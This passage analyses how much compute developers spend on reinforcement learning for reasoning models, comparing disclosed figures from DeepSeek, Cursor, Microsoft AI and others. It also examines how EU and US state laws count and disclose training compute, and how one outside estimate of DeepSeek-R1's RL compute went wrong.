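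Cursor compares post-training as a whole with pre-training, so the RL alone could have used less compute. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training compute, and Composer 1 used a twentieth as much, Composer 1's RL already used more than about 5% of the compute used for pre-training.

Cursor does not say whether it measured compute in FLOP or GPU-hours, so the ratio of RL to pre-training compute could be well below 100% in FLOP. It also does not give the base model's name or size. A fairly modest RL run can pass 100% if the base model took little compute to pre-train, so the claim is little help in estimating how large the run was.

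Compute is harder to account for in Cursor's next model, Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Before starting RL, Cursor continued the pre-training on a large body of text that was mostly code. It used sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this training, then extended the sequence length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning. In a ratio for Composer 2, Cursor's continued pre-training would have to count either as pre-training, along with Moonshot's, or as part of the compute Cursor used to turn Kimi into a programming agent.

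The body of the report describes the training system in detail but gives no total for either stage in FLOP, GPU-hours or tokens. During RL, Cursor ran the forward pass of the model's expert layers in a 4-bit format and the backward pass in an 8-bit one, so anyone converting GPU-hours into FLOP would have to choose between two peak speeds for the same training step. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each task ran in its own virtual machine, and a single cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. A FLOP count leaves out the computing resources they used.

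The report gives a rough indication of what the twentyfold increase in RL achieved. On CursorBench, the company's own test of programming tasks, Composer 1 scored 38.0 and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2. Composer 2, with the new base model, continued pre-training and its own RL, scored 61.3, while Kimi K2.5 without Cursor's training scored 36.0. Composer 2's gain was larger, but Cursor had changed several things at once, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the gain came from RL compute.

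For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from working software and the model has to rebuild it. Compute need not have grown 25-fold. If synthetic tasks had made up a tenth of Composer 2's tasks and the number of other tasks stayed the same, the total would have been only 3.4 times as large. Compute also depends on the number and length of rollouts for each task.

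A figure of 85% of total compute also circulates for Composer 2.5, but it does not appear in the text of Cursor's announcement. If it means that Cursor's own training took 85% and Moonshot's took 15%, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot, on continued pre-training as well as RL. The figure is too uncertain to use as an RL-to-pre-training ratio until Cursor states it in words and defines it.

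In the announcement, Cursor writes that it and xAI are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. It gives no unit and doesn't say which model it is comparing against, though it probably means Composer 2.5.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Most of the models so far used a base model from another company or imitated reasoning from another company's model. *MAI-Thinking-1* describes Microsoft AI's attempt to do without both. Microsoft AI pre-trained its own base model on text from which it tried to remove anything written by AI, and started RL from a checkpoint that had not been trained on examples of model reasoning. The base model has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, followed by 3.55 trillion in mid-training. By the usual rule, the two stages together took 7.0e24 FLOP, about twice as much as V3.

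Microsoft AI then used RL to train three specialist models separately. One was trained on science, mathematics and competitive programming, another on software engineering and tool use, and the third on helpfulness and safety. It merged them by fine-tuning a single model on reasoning collected from all three. Science and coding supplied 89% of the tokens in that data because their reasoning was much longer. A final, light round of RL improved safety and style.

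Microsoft AI's report gives many of its training settings. The company generated 128 rollouts per problem, compared with DeepSeek's 16, and raised the limit on rollout length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each training batch held at most 12,000 rollouts, packed into 7,040 sequences by joining short rollouts together. At that batch size, a thousand steps involve at least 7 million rollouts, more than R1-Zero's entire run.

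Microsoft AI's largest RL job used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, with 4,096 generating rollouts and 768 updating the model. A job of that size uses as many chip-hours in 21 hours as DeepSeek used for all of R1-Zero, and the GB300 is much faster than the H800 chips DeepSeek used.

Microsoft AI mentions training runs that lasted "thousands of steps", but gives neither the exact number of steps nor the chip-hours for any of the specialists. The settings allow a rough estimate of the compute used. If each step used 10,000 rollouts with an average of 20,000 tokens, a thousand steps would take 5.6e22 FLOP, or 0.8% of pre-training compute. Three specialists with 3,000 steps each would take about 7%. The average length is a guess, and these estimates change in proportion to it.

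The true figure would also include rollouts that Microsoft AI generated but never trained on. To save compute, it first had the model attempt each problem 16 times, and dropped the problem if the model got none right or at least 13 right. Otherwise it generated the full set of 128 rollouts and kept the problem only if between 10% and 80% of them were correct. If nine out of ten problems failed the first check, those nine would produce 144 rollouts, more than the 128 for the one that passed. Microsoft AI does not report how many problems it dropped.

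The start of the final training run is also hard to identify. Some early runs collapsed because small numerical differences between the generating and training software built up until performance fell sharply. To recover, Microsoft AI fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on about a million successful solutions from the earlier RL, then continued RL on that copy. It used the same method to carry progress over to newer base models. The finished model therefore benefited from RL on earlier base models, which a compute count starting at the last restart would leave out.

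The RL also required compute to prepare the tasks, although this is not training in the narrow sense. Microsoft AI rated the difficulty of science problems by having models of four different strengths attempt each one several times, and built a dataset of more than 5 million examples. For software engineering, it used an AI agent to try to turn 4.87 million code changes from GitHub into working test environments, of which about 266,000 passed every check.

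### The range and the trend

The FLOP figures in the table are calculations. Those based on GPU-hours assume 5 to 20% utilization. They include the figure for Beam, which also assumes that each of Reflection's chips is equal to an H100 and that the chips ran for the full four weeks.

| Model | Reported by the developer | RL FLOP (calculated) | RL-to-pre-training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours; 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts | 1.8e22 to 7.2e22 | 0.5 to 2.2% in FLOP, 3.8% in GPU-hours (calculated) |
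| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and data creation | 147,000 H800-hours; $294,000 | 2.6e22 to 1.0e23 | 0.8 to 3.2% in FLOP, 5.5% in GPU-hours (calculated) |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | 2.5e22 to 1.0e23 | 0.06 to 0.25% (calculated) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90 steps of 512 rollouts | 5e19, from estimated tokens | Under 0.01% (calculated) |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s for three weeks; $534,700 | 4.6e22 to 1.8e23 | Not calculated |
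| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training budget relative to pre-training | Not calculated | Over 10% in cost, all post-training (reported) |
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times Composer 1's RL | No absolute figure | Over 100%, all post-training, unit not given (reported) |
| Composer 2 | Methods and hardware, without totals | No absolute figure | None |
| Composer 2.5 | 25 times Composer 2's synthetic tasks | No absolute figure | None |
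| MAI-Thinking-1 | Up to 4,864 GB300s; 7,040 packed sequences per batch | 5.6e22 per thousand steps, if rollouts average 20,000 tokens | 0.8% per thousand steps (calculated) |
| Beam | 10,500 chips for four weeks; over 100 million rollouts | 1.3e24 to 5.0e24 | 38 to 150% (calculated) |

The ratios of RL compute to base-model compute differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and release dates don't explain much of that variation. Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra came out within months of R1. Llama-Nemotron Ultra used almost the same number of GPU-hours for RL as R1, but its ratio is about a thirteenth of R1's because Meta had used much more compute to train the base model. The absolute figure is therefore a better first measure of how much RL a developer did.

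The figures in Beam's row are probably too high. Even the lower one, 1.3e24 FLOP, would require rollouts to average about 67,000 tokens. That is possible for long programming tasks, but if the average was 20,000 tokens, the RL took about 3.7e23 FLOP, or 11% of pre-training. R1-Zero's settings also suggest utilization at or below the bottom of the range. Real RL runs may often achieve less than 5% utilization, in which case the FLOP figures for R1, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and MiniMax-M1 are too high as well.

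Even so, the trend is upward. The best evidence comes from comparing models by the same developer, since methods and ways of counting are likely to change less. DeepSeek went from 5.5% to more than 10% of pre-training cost, and Cursor increased RL twentyfold on a single base model. The number of chips has grown too. DeepSeek used 512 for R1 in early 2025, while the largest job for MAI-Thinking-1 used almost ten times as many and Beam twenty times as many. Beam's RL may have taken up to 70 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's.

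Part of this growth comes from the kind of task. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because checking the answers took long enough to slow training. Cursor, Reflection and Microsoft AI trained heavily on such tasks. An agent that reads files, runs tests and tries again produces much longer rollouts than a model answering a mathematics question. Cursor mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens for Composer 2.5, several times R1-Zero's highest rollout limit.

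### From open models to closed ones

An estimate of a closed model's RL compute from the ratios in the table depends heavily on which model's ratio is used. For a model with 1e26 FLOP of pre-training, R1's ratio would give roughly 1e24 to 3e24 FLOP of RL, while Composer 1.5's would give at least 1e26 if the claim refers to FLOP and RL made up nearly all of the post-training.

There are also reasons to doubt that either one applies. Except for Llama 3.1 405B, the base models in the table with known pre-training totals took less than 1e25 FLOP, while the largest closed training runs had passed 1e26 in total by the time of o3. RL compute may not grow in proportion to pre-training compute. A laboratory might run out of good tasks before it ran out of chips, which would keep the ratio low. But it might also be able to afford many more tasks than DeepSeek or Cursor could.

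Developers that borrow a base model also face a different choice. Cursor did not have to pre-train Kimi K2.5, so it could put all of its own training compute into improving the model for programming, whereas OpenAI has to divide its chips between pre-training and RL. A ratio above 100% may therefore be sensible for Cursor and wasteful for OpenAI. Nvidia's tiny ratio is misleading in the other direction, because Nvidia got both the base model and much of the reasoning from elsewhere.

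A frontier laboratory has no stronger model to learn from, so it probably needs more RL than Nvidia or Microsoft did to reach a given level. Epoch AI makes this point about o1 and o3. The lack of a stronger model may matter less for later models, because a laboratory can reuse reasoning from its own earlier ones, as Microsoft AI did each time it moved to a new base model. MAI-Thinking-1 would be the best guide to how much compute reasoning training takes without learning from another company's models, but unfortunately its chip-hours are not public.

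Developers tend to publish figures that make them look good. A low cost suited DeepSeek, which had a reputation for efficiency, and a high ratio suited Cursor, which wanted to show that it had done more than rebrand someone else's model. Microsoft AI published the size of its largest job but not how long the job ran. The models with usable figures are therefore not a random sample of reasoning models, and closed models could fall outside the range in the table.

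## Which figures the law requires, and who gets to see them

The law requires some developers to count their training compute. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois use a compute total to decide which developers have extra duties. Each total includes at least part of the RL compute, but none of these laws requires a developer to report RL compute separately or to publish the total.

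### What Europe counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 1e25 FLOP. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. MAI-Thinking-1, whose pre-training and mid-training took 7.0e24 FLOP, would exceed the threshold if post-training added more than 3e24 FLOP, about 43% of the compute used in those earlier stages.

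The detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex on compute lists pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning but does not mention reinforcement learning, so developers have to work out how its parts fit these rules.

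| Compute used in reasoning training | Does it count toward 1e25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating rollouts, including discarded ones | Very probably, as synthetic data |
| Generating worked solutions for fine-tuning | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Running a reward model or judge | Probably, under the general rule |
| Training a reward model or critic | No |
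| Training a model whose outputs the developer distills | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that contributed only lessons for the staff | No |

The entry for rollouts relies on an example in the guidelines. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. By the same logic, the compute for a rollout also counts when the software drops it because every rollout in its group earned the same reward.

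The exclusion for distillation could remove much of the RL compute from a developer's total. Read literally, the guidelines treat Microsoft AI's three RL-trained specialists as parent models in a distillation. Under that reading, the company does not have to count the compute used to train them, only the compute used to generate the reasoning on which MAI-Thinking-1 was trained. If it had averaged the specialists' weights instead, all of their training compute would count. The Commission could object that the specialists' training contributed to the final model's capabilities, but the exclusion applies even when the parent is an earlier version of the same model.

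For models below the systemic-risk class, the guidelines use a narrower count of compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is unclear whether generating rollouts qualifies. In the *Divergent Paths* experiment, generation took 89% of the compute, so a count that excluded it would include the remaining 11%.

The guidelines' formulas also suit pre-training better than RL. One formula multiplies the number of forward passes by the combined operations of a forward and a backward pass. RL uses two forward passes per token, so the formula gives 12N FLOP per token instead of 8N.

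### Who sees the European figure

Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. The Act's list of contents for this documentation includes training compute and training time. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

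A developer whose model will pass 1e25 FLOP must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this, which can be before training starts. The Commission wants the figure in FLOP to two significant figures, with a description of how the developer estimated it. The notification section contains nothing about sending a new figure if RL turns out larger than planned, though the developer must keep the documentation up to date.

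The Commission must keep this information confidential. The public gets a summary of the training content, which covers data rather than compute. The Act also provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, but being on the list doesn't prove that a model passed 1e25 FLOP, since the Commission can designate models on other grounds.

Even an official who reads the notification may learn little about RL, because the compute estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. Suppose a developer reports 2.3e25 FLOP and the official also knows that pre-training used exactly 2e25. The true total could be anywhere from 1.6e25 to 3.0e25, so RL and the rest of post-training could have used anywhere from almost no compute to half as much as pre-training.

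The Commission could presumably get a better answer by asking developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information from them and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. That extension would cover o1, o3 and Grok 4 if they were on sale in the EU before that date.

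### Modifying a borrowed model

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion and expects few modifications to meet it at present.

A company that used 4e24 FLOP to post-train another developer's base model, itself trained with 3e24 FLOP, would have to document its modification, because it would be well over the threshold of a third of the original training compute (1e24 FLOP). The systemic-risk count includes the original training, but the total of 7e24 FLOP would still be below the 1e25 threshold. If the company used 8e24 FLOP for post-training instead, the total would be 1.1e25, and it would also have to notify the Commission.

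Cursor says Composer 1.5's post-training took more compute than its base model's pre-training. If Cursor meant FLOP, post-training was at least three times the one-third threshold. If it meant GPU-hours, post-training could fall below the threshold, because the conversion used above for Grok 4 would put a stage that just exceeded pre-training at 29% of pre-training FLOP. Leaving out rollout generation, as the narrower count may allow, would lower that to about 21%.

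If a company modifying a model doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 1e25 FLOP (about 3.3e24) when the original carries systemic risk and a third of 1e23 (about 3.3e22) when it doesn't. The threshold for the same modification could therefore differ by a factor of 100, depending on the original model's class.

A third of the original compute is also a high threshold for RL. The Commission chose it because it expected a modification of that size to change the model significantly. R1-Zero learned to reason with RL that took at most about 2% of V3's pre-training compute, so another company doing the same to V3 would have fallen far below the threshold. Nvidia's RL on Llama 3.1 405B would have needed at least 130 times as much compute to reach it. On fine-tuning, *European Commission publishes guidelines on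 obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that its lawyers have seen institutions quickly change what an open model can do with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute.

OpenAI or Anthropic could use three times as much compute for RL as for pre-training without triggering this rule, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training starts as work on the same model and counts the RL compute towards that model's total. A company that modifies another developer's systemic-risk model and passes the one-third threshold has to notify the Commission of the compute that triggered the duty, which appears to mean the compute used for the modification alone. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a separate figure for post-training, although the figure would combine RL with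 any continued pre-training.

### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws set a higher threshold and name reinforcement learning. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations, counting both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same wording. All three laws put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

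New York amended its bill to reach this definition. The New York State Senate's earlier text also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, and it covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however little compute the distillation took. The amended version covers a distilled model only if its compute exceeds 1e26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

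None of the three definitions specifies which parts of RL to count. A developer could use 9e25 FLOP for pre-training, 9e24 for RL updates and 3e24 to generate the rollouts. That totals 1.02e26 FLOP, enough for the law to apply, but only 9.9e25 if generation is excluded, which is not enough. The plain wording suggests that generation counts, since RL can't happen without it, but the statutes have no equivalent of the Commission's annex to confirm that.

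The state laws also lack a one-third rule. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used or intends to use, so a company that builds on another company's base model probably can't count as one until its own training reaches 1e26 FLOP. Reaching that threshold with a base model the size of Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, would take about 390 trillion rollout tokens.

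A developer whose model crosses the threshold doesn't have to publish a compute figure. Before releasing a frontier model, it has to publish a transparency report with its contact details, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The most outsiders can infer about compute is that the developer believes its model took more than 1e26 operations. They can't tell whether it took 1.1e26 or 1e27, or whether it crossed the threshold in pre-training or only because of RL.

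New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement that gives names, addresses, owners and contacts. The responsible office in each state can require other information in the statement, so either state could ask for compute figures without a new law. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, an outside auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary to check a large developer's compliance. To confirm which models the law covers, the auditor might well need the compute records, including those for RL. The developer can forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes, and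 it can redact trade secrets from the published report.

| Rule | Threshold | Who receives a compute figure | What the public can infer | Separate RL figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | The Commission on notification; authorities on request | That a listed model probably passed the threshold | Not required |
| California SB 53 | 1e26 operations | Nobody by default | That a reported frontier model passed the threshold | Not required |
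| New York RAISE Act | 1e26 operations | The state office, if it asks | The same as in California | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1e26 operations | The state agency, if it asks; possibly auditors | The same as in California | Not required |

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition, taking into account whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Whether a model meets a compute threshold is hard for outsiders to verify while developers keep their totals private, and it becomes harder as RL grows, because outsiders have less information for estimating RL compute than pre-training compute.

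### The arguments over disclosure

Voluntary disclosure does not make up for what the laws leave out. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. They found that training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, size and training method in 2023, it cited competition and the safety implications of large models. The states accept similar reasons for redacting the documents they require: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The competitive argument is stronger for an RL figure than for a total, because a rival could learn how far RL can be scaled up and still improve a model before using its own chips to find out. The security argument seems weaker for a compute figure alone, because it doesn't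 reveal the model's weights or training method, though it could help a hostile government plan how many chips it needs.

Securities law could also make a company's lawyers cautious about publishing a compute ratio. Investors can sue a company that sells shares over misleading statements, and a ratio with no agreed definition is easy to get wrong. Financial filings, where they exist, describe spending in dollars, so the company doesn't have to define a FLOP count.

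The California Legislature found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Developers see secrecy as a way to protect their competitive advantage, while this finding implies that secrecy can weaken competition. The legislature also found that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public, and it called for mandatory, standardized and objective reporting. It did not then require developers to report compute, which suggests that it regarded the amount of compute mainly as a way to decide whom the law covers.

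Europe's one-third rule is a more practical reason to publish training compute, because a company that modifies another developer's model needs the original's figure to work out its own legal duties. The Commission considers training compute reasonably straightforward for developers to estimate, so the effort involved is a weak reason to withhold it. Developers could meet this need by publishing one rounded total per model, which would not reveal how they divided compute between pre-training and RL.

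## Outside estimates from tokens, hardware and budgets

When a developer doesn't publish its RL compute, outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and the number of tokens it probably generated, or they can take the company's computing budget and subtract what went to other uses. The best-known token-based estimate is for DeepSeek-R1. It dates from early 2025, months before DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, so comparing the two is a rare test of the method.

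### R1 from its tokens

Ege Erdil made the estimate for Epoch AI soon after R1's release. To find how many tokens R1-Zero generated during RL, he needed the number of training steps, the questions per step, the attempts per question and the average length of an attempt. He read about 8,000 steps and an average length of about 4,000 tokens from graphs in DeepSeek's first paper on R1. The other two numbers weren't in the paper, so he took them from DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts per question.

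8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Erdil multiplied this by V3's 37 billion active parameters and by 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and got about 6.1e23 FLOP. Epoch AI later described this as about 20% of the compute used to pre-train V3.

Erdil's 8 FLOP match the usual count of 8N only by coincidence. He counted 4 FLOP for generation instead of 2 because V3's attention mechanism saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Its attention takes as much compute as the weights once about 5,000 tokens precede the current one, compared with around 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. He then added 4 FLOP for the backward pass and reused the forward pass from generation for the update. Separate forward passes for the update and the reference model would have raised the count to 12 FLOP and the total to about 9e23.

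To convert FLOP to dollars, Erdil assumed that RL ran as efficiently as V3's pre-training, which he estimated reached 23% of the chips' peak 8-bit throughput. That implies about 490,000 H800-hours, or about $1 million at $2 an hour.

He then checked whether the result was plausible in two ways, and both seemed to support it. Training steps happen one after another, so the run had to last at least as long as it takes to write 8,000 successive responses of 4,000 tokens, or 32 million tokens in a row. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second, which gives a minimum of seven to eight days. He also calculated what generating 2 trillion tokens would have cost at DeepSeek's prices for V3. The total was at most $2.2 million at the normal price of $1.10 per million output tokens, and about $600,000 at the discounted rate.

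### The test

DeepSeek later reported 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and by the chip's 16-bit peak gives the most arithmetic those chips could have done:

101,000 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 × utilization = 3.6e23 FLOP × utilization

Erdil's 6.1e23 FLOP would have required the chips to run at 170% of their peak speed. At a utilization of 5 to 20%, they did 1.8e22 to 7.2e22 FLOP, so his estimate was too high by a factor of 8 to 34. Even with the rest of R1's training included, all 147,000 chip-hours at peak speed would come to only 5.2e23 FLOP, which is still below his estimate.

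If all of R1-Zero's training had used 8-bit arithmetic, the gap would be smaller but would remain. Erdil assumed a version of the H800 with an 8-bit peak of about 1.5e15 FLOP per second. At that peak, the same utilization range would give 2.8e22 to 1.1e23 FLOP, making Erdil's estimate 6 to 22 times too high. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a peak of 2e15 for the H100, which it treats as equal to the H800's. With that peak, the estimate would be 4 to 17 times too high, and the chips would have needed 84% utilization to reach Erdil's figure.

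The number format does not affect how many tokens DeepSeek generated. DeepSeek's published settings allow at most 211 billion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's figure.

| Quantity for R1-Zero | Erdil's estimate | From DeepSeek's disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
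| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | At most 211 billion |
| Chips | 2,048 | 512 |
| Duration | 7 to 8 days | About 8 days |
| H800-hours | About 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | About $1 million | $202,000 |

### Where the estimate went wrong

Nearly all of the error came from the number of rollouts per step. Erdil assumed 65,536, which is 128 times the 512 that DeepSeek generated. He called this number the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation, but the alternative he mentioned, 512 questions per step, would only have halved the result.

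"Batch size" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the number of questions or the number of attempts. If Erdil had read the 1,024 as attempts, he would have estimated about 9.5e21 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 2 to 8 on the 16-bit test.

He also underestimated the number of steps and left out the reference model's compute, which made his overestimate smaller. Responses may also have been longer than he assumed. If they did average 4,000 tokens, the published settings and DeepSeek's 10 FLOP per parameter per token give 7.9e21 FLOP. His estimate would then be 77 times too high, and the chips would have run at about 2% of their 16-bit peak.

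The plausibility checks could not have caught the mistake. Erdil was right about the duration, since DeepSeek's run lasted about 198 hours, but duration depends on the number of steps and the length of each response. With enough chips, a developer can generate 65,000 responses in parallel in the same time as 500. The price check multiplied the same 2 trillion tokens by a different cost per token.

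The dollar estimate was more accurate than the FLOP estimate, at about five times the actual cost. Erdil greatly overestimated the number of tokens but greatly underestimated the machine time each one took, so the two errors partly cancelled. He had considered whether low utilization could make RL as expensive as pre-training, which by his count would have required about 5% of the 8-bit peak, and dismissed such figures as unrealistic. The actual utilization was probably even lower, at about 3% of that peak or less, but RL remained cheap because DeepSeek generated so few tokens.

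The correction also makes DeepSeek's later fine-tuning larger relative to RL. Erdil estimated that this fine-tuning used 800,000 examples averaging 8,000 tokens, and that DeepSeek trained on them twice. By the usual rule, that takes 2.8e21 FLOP, which is less than 0.5% of his figure for RL, but 14% if R1-Zero's RL took 2e22 FLOP.

Some conclusions drawn from the estimate still hold. Epoch AI compared the $1 million with the tens of millions of dollars that leading laboratories often spent on pre-training, and argued that the laboratories had room to increase RL budgets by several orders of magnitude. A cost of $200,000 leaves even more room for such an increase.

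### Using the method on closed models

Erdil knew the exact size of R1 and had graphs of its training. Nobody outside OpenAI has that information for o1 or its successors. If an estimate multiplies four independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 4, or 16 if all the errors are in the same direction. Erdil's estimate of R1's batch size was off by much more than that, even though he took the figure from the same developer's earlier work.

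A closed model's price is weak evidence of its size. At the time of Erdil's estimate, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged about $2.20 for R1. Erdil thought most of the difference was OpenAI's markup, while Epoch AI later inferred from o1's higher inference costs that o1 was probably the larger model.

Markups can change quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent about 88% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 15% a year later. Anyone who used the 2025 share to infer compute per token from Anthropic's 2026 prices would have overestimated it about sixfold.

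Another approach is to start with R1's compute and adjust it, as in the chain of comparisons from R1 through o1 and o3 to Grok 4. R1 would be a poor baseline if it had learned mainly by imitating OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers deny this, saying R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output. But the chain began with Erdil's figure of 6e23 FLOP, and correcting that figure creates problems for the later estimates.

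### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's total training compute at about 5e26 FLOP. If xAI's launch slide means that RL and pre-training used the same number of FLOP, each took 2.5e26. If it means that they used the same number of GPU-hours, and utilization was 35% in pre-training and 10% in RL, then RL took about 1.1e26 FLOP.

The size of xAI's cluster gives some reason to prefer the lower figure. If all 200,000 of its GPUs ran at 10% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, they would complete about 1.7e24 FLOP a day. At that rate, an RL stage of 2.5e26 FLOP would occupy the entire cluster for 146 days, while one of 1.1e26 FLOP would take 65. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than five months before Grok 4, and it needed some chips for experiments and customers. The higher figure is still possible, since running at 20% of peak or using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time, and xAI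 may have started the RL before Grok 3 came out.

Either figure is hard to reconcile with the corrected estimate for R1. All of R1's training, including R1-Zero, took about 2.6e22 FLOP at 5% utilization. If o1 used the same amount, o3 used ten times as much as o1, and Grok 4 used ten times as much as o3, then Grok 4's RL took 2.6e24 FLOP. That is half a percent of Epoch AI's total for the model, which is far too little to describe as RL "at pretraining scale".

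At least one step in the chain must be wrong, most likely the assumption that o1 used as much RL compute as R1. If the two tenfold steps are right, o1 would have needed about 40 times as much RL compute as R1 to fit the lower figure for Grok 4, and almost 100 times as much to fit the higher one. OpenAI could well have used that much more, since it had more chips than DeepSeek and was developing the method from scratch. Alternatively, Grok 4 may have used much more than ten times o3's RL compute, or xAI's slide may have been imprecise about the scale. The corrected R1 figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it removes the main reason for estimating o1's RL compute at around 6e23 FLOP.

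Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. This puts only a loose limit on GPT-5's RL compute. If GPT-4.5 took 3e26 FLOP and GPT-5's pre-training took 5e25, for example, GPT-5's RL could have used just under 2.5e26 FLOP, nearly five times its pre-training compute, and its total would still have been lower.

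Outside estimates can also be circular. An analyst who concludes that GPT-5's total training compute was lower has to assume some limit on its RL compute, so the conclusion isn't evidence that the RL was small. For later closed models, outsiders often lack a good estimate of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on the training compute of closed frontier models is limited after early 2025.

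### Working down from research budgets

A company's spending on RL compute can't exceed its total spending on research and development (R&D) compute, which financial documents sometimes reveal. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses such documents to estimate how much of that total went to the runs that produced released models.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars (calculated) |
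|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the other figure in each ratio, the compute cost of the released models. They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little, and converted FLOP into dollars. Both figures for OpenAI are estimates.

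They matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because the computing comes before the release. If spending grows fourfold a year, it rises 41% each quarter, so changing the delay by a quarter would change the ratio by about that much.

Denain and Wu ran a simulation of 50,000 draws to see how much the uncertain inputs could change the result. In each draw, they sampled a utilization rate, a price per GPU-hour and a FLOP count for every model without a reliable one, then recalculated the ratio. Utilization and price followed lognormal distributions, with one draw in ten falling below the assumed range and one in ten above it. All models in a draw shared the same price and utilization conditions, because Denain and Wu considered these largely a matter of the market and the period. This makes the final range wider and probably more realistic, since an error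 common to all the models doesn't average out.

One product, MiniMax's video generator Hailuo, still had a large effect on the company's share. Training Hailuo 02 cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. The lower figure is too low, because it leaves out Hailuo's training runs but keeps Hailuo's research in the budget. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing services it bought from others but not the hardware it owns.

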